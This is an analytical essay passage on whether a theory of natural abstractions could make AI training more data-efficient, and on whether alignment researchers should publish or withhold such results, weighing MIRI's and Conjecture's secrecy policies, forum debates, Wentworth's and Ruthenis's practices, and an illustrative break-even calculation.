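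They also have weaknesses that matter for testing a new theory. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement wasn't luck, whereas the best human experts did this from the start. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. Relying on a known scoring method may not be a serious weakness here, because developers can easily measure whether a network learns from less data.

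Computing could be a tighter limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, multiplying research labour by ten without adding computing makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the machines. If a theory's benefit appears only at large scales, small tests could miss it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that automated researchers might find much better algorithms that bring little benefit until developers have enough computing to use them.

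AI is already speeding up work inside the leading AI companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, which evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, while Tadepalli attributes less than half. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Pachocki thinks this could change quickly, as AI's abilities in mathematics did when OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results, and that a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

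A surge of AI-driven improvements would shorten the time between a theorem's publication and its use, but it would also reduce what the theorem adds. AI systems that can turn a proof about natural latents into a training method can probably find other methods too, and systems that do original mathematics might find the proof themselves. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, a tenfold saving that now equals 15 months of progress would equal less than eight. Publication would therefore make the most difference while AI systems can apply a theory but can't yet produce an equally good one. For pretraining, that period may already have begun, and it may be short.

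### What would show a counterfactual gain

A fair test would add the theory to the best existing methods, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the efficiency gains from separate improvements and got 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Suppose a penalty based on natural latents made training five times more efficient by itself, but only 1.2 times more efficient when combined with well-filtered text and strong weight decay. At a sixfold yearly improvement, developers would match that 1.2-fold gain without the theory in about five weeks.

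The test would also have to cover a range of scales. If the saving shrank as the networks and datasets grew, that would suggest large networks learn the same structure anyway. If it held steady or grew, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, premise 5 would look much stronger. A BabyLM-sized experiment would be a start that takes little compute, but it couldn't settle how the saving changes with scale.

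Researchers would need to check that the theory was responsible for any improvement. They could train a second network with the same penalty but a deliberately wrong division of the data into parts, much as Adly tested a wrong symmetry. If the wrong division helped just as much, the benefit would come from having an extra penalty and not from natural latents. They would also have to count any computing used to estimate the latents, including what a teacher network uses.

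Even without a new training method, developers could learn something by saving copies of an ordinary network throughout training and measuring when natural latents appear in it. If most appeared within the first 1% of the training text, knowing them in advance would save very little data. If many appeared only near the end, and performance improved when they did, knowing them in advance could save more.

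The hardest part is showing that developers would not soon have found the same method themselves. Researchers could test this directly with AI research systems. They could give only some of the systems a published theorem about natural latents, give all of them the rest of the literature, and set them the same data-efficiency problem with the same computing budget. If the systems with the theorem consistently found better methods, and the others didn't catch up when given several times the budget, that would be good evidence for premise 5.

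## Whether to publish, and what abstraction researchers have done

A researcher who proves a new theorem about abstraction usually can't tell whether it will make AI training more efficient, but still has to decide whether to publish it. Alignment researchers have argued about such decisions for years, and a few organisations have adopted formal rules for them. Most known work on natural abstractions is public, although two researchers have said they keep some related ideas private.

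### The case for withholding

Safety researchers want to learn how to control very capable AI before anyone builds it. A discovery that makes all AI training more efficient gives them less time to do the same work. One forum post urges alignment researchers to stop publishing nearly all of their ideas, and to judge each result by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. AI developers have more people and money, so they are better placed to exploit results useful to both. Alignment may also require more sequential steps, which extra researchers can't speed up.

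Publication is also irreversible, while a researcher who withholds a theorem can still publish it later. That is a reason to wait if the researcher expects to learn more about the risk in the meantime.

When several people have the same result, whether it gets published depends on the least cautious of them. Suppose five researchers independently find a result that would be harmful to publish, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 67%. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from the alignment company Conjecture, similarly argues that more capabilities work happens than is ideal because any group can do it without asking the others.

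The essay also argues that researchers should distrust their own reasons for going ahead, because investment, prestige and publications all reward progress in capabilities, which makes arguments for it easier to find than arguments against it. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disagreed about the incentives. In the commenter's experience, alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to a danger, and their peers reward them for working on safety. Both accounts are impressions, and the incentives probably vary between workplaces.

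### How large the speed-up might be

The case for withholding research is weaker the less its publication would speed up capabilities. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a post quoted in the Conjecture essay that safety research accounts for a small part of total progress in capabilities, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding more people at the same time brings diminishing returns.

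A commenter in a related discussion put numbers on this argument. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, the commenter would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding 10% more people to capabilities work might speed up progress by 3%. A 1% speed-up would mean that a system due in ten years arrived about 36 days sooner.

The 1% figure already covers all alignment researchers together, which answers the Conjecture essay's objection that small accelerations would quickly add up if every one of them reasoned this way. A better objection is that the figure is a guess, and the commenter agreed that the facts of a particular case could overturn it.

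The essay's other objection is that early gains compound, so if progress is exponential, a small push now can bring dangerous AI forward by a lot. Critics in the comments pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 10% today, from 1 to 1.1. Ten years later it will be 1,126 instead of 1,024, so the gap will have grown about a thousandfold. But the field will still be only 50 days ahead, because it takes 50 days to grow by 10%.

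The same is true of faster kinds of growth, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. If someone moves a runner 100 metres up the track, the runner finishes earlier by however long those 100 metres would have taken, even if the last lap is much faster than the first.

The head start can grow if the discovery also speeds up later research. One commenter gave the example of an impressive demonstration that leads companies to invest sooner. A small result can have a large effect this way, but the effect comes through publicity and money. A theorem about coins and dice is unlikely to attract much investment, though a demonstration that a network learned from a tenth of the usual data might.

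Participants in the related discussion disagreed about whether this had already happened with ChatGPT. One blamed an alignment team at OpenAI, whose work on making models follow instructions had allowed ChatGPT to arrive much earlier. That had made Google more competitive and drawn billions of dollars into AI. The commenter who gave the 1% estimate replied that the excitement came mostly from OpenAI releasing ChatGPT free to anyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting much attention. If that is right, researchers can limit the side effects of some results by choosing how to present them.

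An average of under 1% is also consistent with a few large exceptions. A typical safety paper is very unlikely to lead to a change as deep as the transformer, but a working method for learning natural abstractions might. The estimate is therefore a good reason not to worry about most theorems, but it offers little reassurance about such a method.

### What secrecy costs

Researchers who withhold their work miss out on criticism. Chan, Lang and Jenner could write their review, *Natural Abstractions*, only because Wentworth had posted his arguments. Readers learned from it that some of his proofs were wrong.

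Publishing doesn't guarantee this kind of checking. In a post on redundant information, Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore some mathematical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up later. Chan, Lang and Jenner were the first to fully formalise the Telephone Theorem, about 18 months after it was made public. This would probably have taken longer if the theorem had been kept secret, because the field is so small that a private group might not include anyone with the time or skill to check a proof.

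Secrecy also makes it harder to attract collaborators. One of the reviewers later recalled that many junior researchers had been excited about natural abstractions in 2023, and thought that interest had since fallen. Likely reasons included that Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentoring in a training programme for alignment researchers. If less public writing reduces interest, full secrecy would presumably reduce it further.

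People who work in private can also misjudge how dangerous their ideas are. In reply to the post urging researchers to stop publishing, one commenter argued that it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much. Another added that researchers far from the frontier tend to overestimate how new their ideas are. If they are too frightened to investigate those ideas, they never find out that they overestimated them.

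The same commenters pointed out that developers already have more ideas than they can try, but don't know which ones work. A proof that natural latents have some attractive property would add one more idea to try. If an experiment showed that a penalty based on natural latents cuts training costs, developers would know where to spend their time. The experiment would therefore be much more sensitive than the proof, even if it contained no new mathematics.

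Finally, a safety method helps only if the people who build AI use it. If a theory of abstraction made it possible to check an AI's goals, the companies training the most capable systems would need it. They could receive it privately, but they are also best able to use it to speed up training.

### A break-even condition

The commenter who gave the 1% estimate suggested judging research by its safety benefit minus some multiple of the acceleration it causes. For a single result, we can write the condition for publishing as

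B > X × p × D

B is the safety benefit of publication, in months of safety work saved. D is how many months sooner dangerous AI would arrive if developers turned the result into a more efficient training method, and p is the chance that publication causes them to do so. X is the number of months of safety work lost for each month sooner that dangerous AI arrives. X is 1 if time matters only because it lets safety researchers continue at their present pace, and higher if governments also need the time to prepare.

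We can estimate D from the size of the efficiency gain. If methods keep improving sixfold a year and developers also use four times as much computing each year, the combined effect is the same as a 24-fold annual increase in computing. A method that made training four times as efficient would then equal ln 4 / ln 24 of a year's progress, or about five months.

The table uses this value of D and sets X to 1. Its safety benefits and chances are invented to show how the condition applies to a description of natural abstractions, a test that recognises them and a procedure that finds them.

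| Result | Safety work saved (B) | Chance of a faster method (p) | Expected time lost (p × D) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.5 months | 1% | 0.05 months | +0.45 months |
| Test | 1 month | 10% | 0.5 months | +0.5 months |
| Procedure | 2 months | 60% | 3 months | −1 month |

On these numbers, researchers should publish the description and the test but withhold the procedure, even though the procedure has the largest safety benefit. The answer for the description is the hardest to overturn, since p would have to rise above 10%. The answer for the test is less clear, because publishing it would only break even if X were 2, and the test would become part of a procedure if someone showed how to use it efficiently as a term in the loss.

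Whether to publish the procedure depends heavily on how soon developers would have found it anyway. If they would have found it a month later, D would be at most one month and the expected loss at most 0.6 months, so publishing would be better. Publishing would also be better if the procedure saved more than three months of safety work. Wentworth hopes that a full theory would let researchers read an AI's concepts reliably, which could be worth far more than three months.

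The procedure also shows the value of waiting. There is a 60% chance that publication loses five months and gains two, and a 40% chance that it only gains two. Suppose the researchers could find out privately which is true, and publish only if the procedure does not speed up training. Their expected gain would be 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 months, less any loss from the delay. That is better than either publishing immediately or never publishing. But if the private experiment shows that the procedure does speed up training, the researchers will have produced the evidence most useful to developers, and will have to keep it secret.

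Some researchers prefer a simpler rule, that safety researchers should keep their effect on general capabilities as small as possible and check this by measurement. In the discussion about ChatGPT, a critic of the cost-benefit approach who favored this rule agreed that the balance of safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but thought people would calculate it badly because they are uncertain, compete with one another, and want to believe that their work is good. Work that makes image classifiers harder to fool, for example, passes the test because it tends to reduce their ordinary accuracy.

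The critic's list of general capabilities includes efficiency and data compression, so under that rule a procedure that made learning more sample-efficient would count as capabilities research whatever its purpose. The rule is easy to apply and hard to abuse, but it would also exclude a method that helped safety enormously and capabilities slightly. The 1% commenter rejected it for that reason, arguing that ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities are better than one unit of safety with none.

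### MIRI and Conjecture

The best-known secrecy policy comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the theory of safe AI. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

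This reverses the usual practice, in which researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says the policy applied to MIRI's research overall. MIRI's new work aimed at "deconfusion", which means replacing muddled thinking about a subject with clear thinking. Wentworth's work on abstraction has a similar aim. Under MIRI's rule, the Telephone Theorem would have stayed private until someone made a case for releasing it.

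At first, secrecy did not stop MIRI from recruiting. The same review reports that MIRI had added three research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful because it would generate data about the consequences of such policies.

Outsiders have struggled to collect that data. One alignment researcher later wrote that some colleagues thought MIRI was too cautious, but that no one could tell who was right without knowing the secrets. By 2024 MIRI was shifting its focus towards policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, because technical work seemed to them very unlikely to make AI safe in time and the alternative was to slow capabilities down. The shift doesn't show whether withholding results had gained any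 time.

Conjecture adopted a more graded policy in 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers information that would bring advanced AI closer, including insights that staff come across while working on alignment. Staff must mark every internal project as secret, private or public. They can share secret projects only with named individuals and private ones only with selected groups. They can share public projects with anyone, but should still use discretion.

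The policy came partly from experience at EleutherAI, an open-source AI community, where keeping sensitive discoveries private had been difficult. Conjecture also decided not to publish its machine learning models by default, though it might make exceptions. EleutherAI continued to work in the open.

The middle level of this system is the most useful for abstraction research. A researcher with a possible training method could show it to a few trusted people for criticism without giving it to every developer. The system also helps a group apply different rules to a theorem, a test and a working algorithm from the same project.

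Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* tells staff not to volunteer that they are keeping a secret but, if asked directly, to admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why. Admitting this is more honest than denying it. Because staff don't volunteer that they have secrets, their silence is only weak evidence that they have none, which limits what we can conclude from a field's public record.

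### The dispute over interpretability

Like abstraction research, interpretability research tries to identify a network's concepts, in its case by working out what the numbers inside the network represent. Both raise the question of whether their results could help developers build better networks, and alignment researchers disagreed about this in 2023.

The commenter who gave the 1% estimate thought that the side effects of interpretability are often "far from zero", and that work that gives real insight into what models are doing is especially likely to have them. If so, that is a problem for a theory of abstraction, because its safety benefit (B) and the chance that it speeds up training (p) would rise together.

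Another participant expected interpretability to inspire better network designs and pointed to a 2022 paper as an early sign. The critic who preferred the simpler rule disagreed, and could not name any case where interpretability had improved the accuracy of a leading model. This is fairly good evidence about the work done up to then, but weaker evidence about the future, because the methods of the time explained only small parts of what networks do.

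The 1% commenter also doubted that clever ideas from safety researchers matter much. In the commenter's view, AI developers already have plenty of clever ideas and have consistently overvalued them compared with simply making networks larger. If safety-minded people did accelerate AI, the commenter argued, it was mainly by training GPT-3, which they did on purpose. By this reasoning, a theory of abstraction would also matter less than scale.

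Another commenter suggested that when researchers have an idea that anyone building advanced AI would have to discover, they keep it private until someone else publishes it, and only then discuss it freely. If the idea is wrong, researchers lose little by not publishing it. If it is right, others will find it anyway, and safety researchers can then begin working with it openly.

This is a sensible rule for safety work, such as a new training method, that only matters once developers have adopted a particular design. It suits natural abstractions less well, because Wentworth wants to use the theory to understand networks that already exist. Until the theory was published, researchers couldn't use it to check real systems.

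### Wentworth and Lorell

Wentworth has developed his theory mostly in public, through blog posts that include his plans, failed attempts and open problems. In 2025 he and Lorell set out the theorems on natural latents and their error bounds in a freely available paper. In a discussion of his 2022 research update, he said he might write a paper on natural abstractions, hoping that scientists who study complex systems would find the subject irresistible and develop it further. This suggests that he was not trying to keep the theory from spreading.

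In the same discussion, however, he declined to explain why he thought deep learning was roughly one transformer-scale advance away from human-level AI, and why he expected that advance to be harder than the transformer had been. He wrote that spelling out which technical hurdles remained was "exactly the sort of thing which potentially accelerates the shift".

Wentworth clearly withheld this to avoid speeding up AI, but it was a list of obstacles rather than a theorem about abstraction. Developers would have learned from the list where to direct their effort. He therefore seems to have published theory while keeping quiet about what AI developers should try next. That is close to what one should do under the break-even condition, although he didn't present it as a general policy.

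Wentworth took a different view of practical methods in the discussion of his 2023 update. A commenter asked what he would do if his work with Lorell went unexpectedly well. He said they would release a product that let people control an image generator or language model by changing its internal workings, rather than try to persuade the major AI companies to adopt their work. He imagined this control working far better than prompting, and expected the companies to try to buy them out or copy what they had done. If they published the methods, he expected wide adoption "within weeks".

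The example shows that he saw rapid copying as a way for safety methods to reach the companies that need them. But it was about steering trained models, not training them with less data, so it isn't evidence that he would release a more efficient learning method. He also argued that poor alignment limits how much money people can make from AI, so better alignment would have a large market.

That argument is good news for adoption, but it also implies a side effect, because a model that people can control precisely is worth more and so attracts more investment. The participants in the ChatGPT discussion disagreed about whether this counts as a gain in capabilities. One said reliability and honesty have large side effects because customers want them. The other replied that a safer product may sell better without being more intelligent, and that the effect on progress is small compared with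 the effect of working on capabilities directly. In the break-even condition, Wentworth's product would have a high B because companies would use it, and its p × D would depend mostly on how much money it attracted.

His prediction also suggests that a training method wouldn't stay secret for long once a product that used it was on sale. If other companies could copy the method by studying the product, withholding the paper would only delay them. A researcher who wants to keep the method secret would have to avoid selling anything that revealed it.

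### Unpublished is not the same as withheld

Some of Wentworth's results stayed unpublished for years for ordinary reasons. The original Telephone Theorem assumes that we can surround part of the world with nested boundaries, so that information has to pass through each one to get out. In May 2022 he said on the AXRP podcast that he now had other theorems that didn't need these boundaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported in March 2023 that he had described to them a new, unpublished version of the Telephone Theorem.

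It is more likely that he had not finished writing up the newer theorems than that he was hiding them. He had mentioned them in a public interview, and the reviewers included a sketch of the new version in the public appendix to their article, which people don't normally do with a dangerous secret.

The same distinction applies to his "abstraction thermometer", the algorithm that was supposed to return a system's abstractions. He repeatedly expected to run experiments soon, and by early 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner worried that there had still been no major ones. But he had publicly reported his failure on the Game of Life. The missing algorithm is therefore evidence that the problem is hard, not that someone has solved it and kept the solution private.

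No abstraction researcher is known to have withheld a finished theorem for fear of speeding up AI, though it could have happened without outsiders knowing. Still, researchers in this field have been willing to say when they were holding something back, and they have described holding back informal ideas about how to build AI.

### Ruthenis's world-models

The clearest statements about withholding come from Thane Ruthenis, who wants to apply the theory of natural abstractions. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes compressing a large, varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. If the world consists of natural abstractions, the shortest description should use them, because stating shared information once is shorter than repeating it. People could then study the result like a very large piece of software, and perhaps learn how to make AI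 safe.

Ruthenis divides the task into three parts:

- **Learning abstractions:** finding the high-level variable behind a given set of low-level ones, such as the cell behind its molecules. This is the problem that Wentworth and Lorell are working on.
- **Recognising them again:** noticing a known object when it appears in different data, as when a pattern in the Game of Life drifts from one set of cells to another.
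- **Assembling the data:** finding ways to cut up raw data so that the same structure appears in many samples.

The first two parts depend on each other. A learner needs many samples of an object to form an abstraction of it, but it can't easily collect them until it can recognise the object. The third part is meant to break this circle, but Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for it.

Ruthenis posted the plan and four more instalments openly in September 2025, and offered between $5 and $100 to anyone who found an important flaw or provided useful information. But in a footnote, Ruthenis asked people to send information privately if spreading it would be dangerous, and gave specific ideas about powerful compression algorithms as an example. In the comments, Ruthenis agreed with a reader that the agenda would require progress in capabilities, and wrote that detailed sketches of such algorithms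 "shouldn't be openly published".

A second exchange shows a drawback of this. A researcher who knew program induction, where computers infer programs from examples, thought the agenda needed a major revolution in that field. The researcher asked what advantage Ruthenis had over the people already working on it, and whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis started to answer, then decided that explaining this advantage in public might be unwise and promised to reply privately. Ruthenis asked the researcher to post an impression of the private answer afterwards, so that other readers would have some indication of what it was.

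That is a reasonable compromise, but readers would still have to trust one person's judgement of an argument they couldn't see. They also couldn't check whether Ruthenis was hiding a dangerous idea or a weak one. Disagreements are easier to examine when the work is public. For example, anyone can now compare Ruthenis's and Wentworth's views on partial information decomposition, which sorts the information in several variables into what they share, what each has alone and what appears only when they are combined. Ruthenis suspects that the abstraction problem is a version of it, while Wentworth had told the 2023 reviewers that he didn't find the approach useful because it deals with small systems.

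The reader who raised the problem of capabilities also asked how Ruthenis would keep a working algorithm safe. Developers had quickly combined transformers with reinforcement learning to make agents, and might do the same with a powerful world-model. Ruthenis would share the sensitive parts only with people who understand the danger, can keep quiet and would contribute something, much as companies protect commercial secrets. The reader thought people in AI were notoriously bad at this, and that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic might once have said similar things.

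Steven Byrnes, who usually begs people not to work out how the brain's neocortex learns, saw the agenda as heading somewhere similar. He said he would grudgingly accept such work from someone who kept the results very secret, released them only with a good explanation of how that would help, and had good judgement about when releasing them would in fact help. He added that it was hard to know whether anyone, including himself, had such judgement.

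Ruthenis's division between public theory and private algorithms assumes that it is difficult to get from the theory to the algorithms. Another footnote in the agenda casts doubt on this. Ruthenis writes that once the theory is fully formal, people could give it to AI systems with superhuman mathematical ability, which would cut years of mathematical work to almost nothing. Ruthenis mentions this as a reason for hope and didn't rely on it in 2025, but anyone else could give a published description of the theory to such systems.

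If a precise description gave AI systems a 20% chance of finding the procedure, and the other figures in the table stayed the same, publishing the description would lose an expected month and save half a month. Researchers would then have to consider withholding the exact statement of a problem, even when they had no idea how to solve it.
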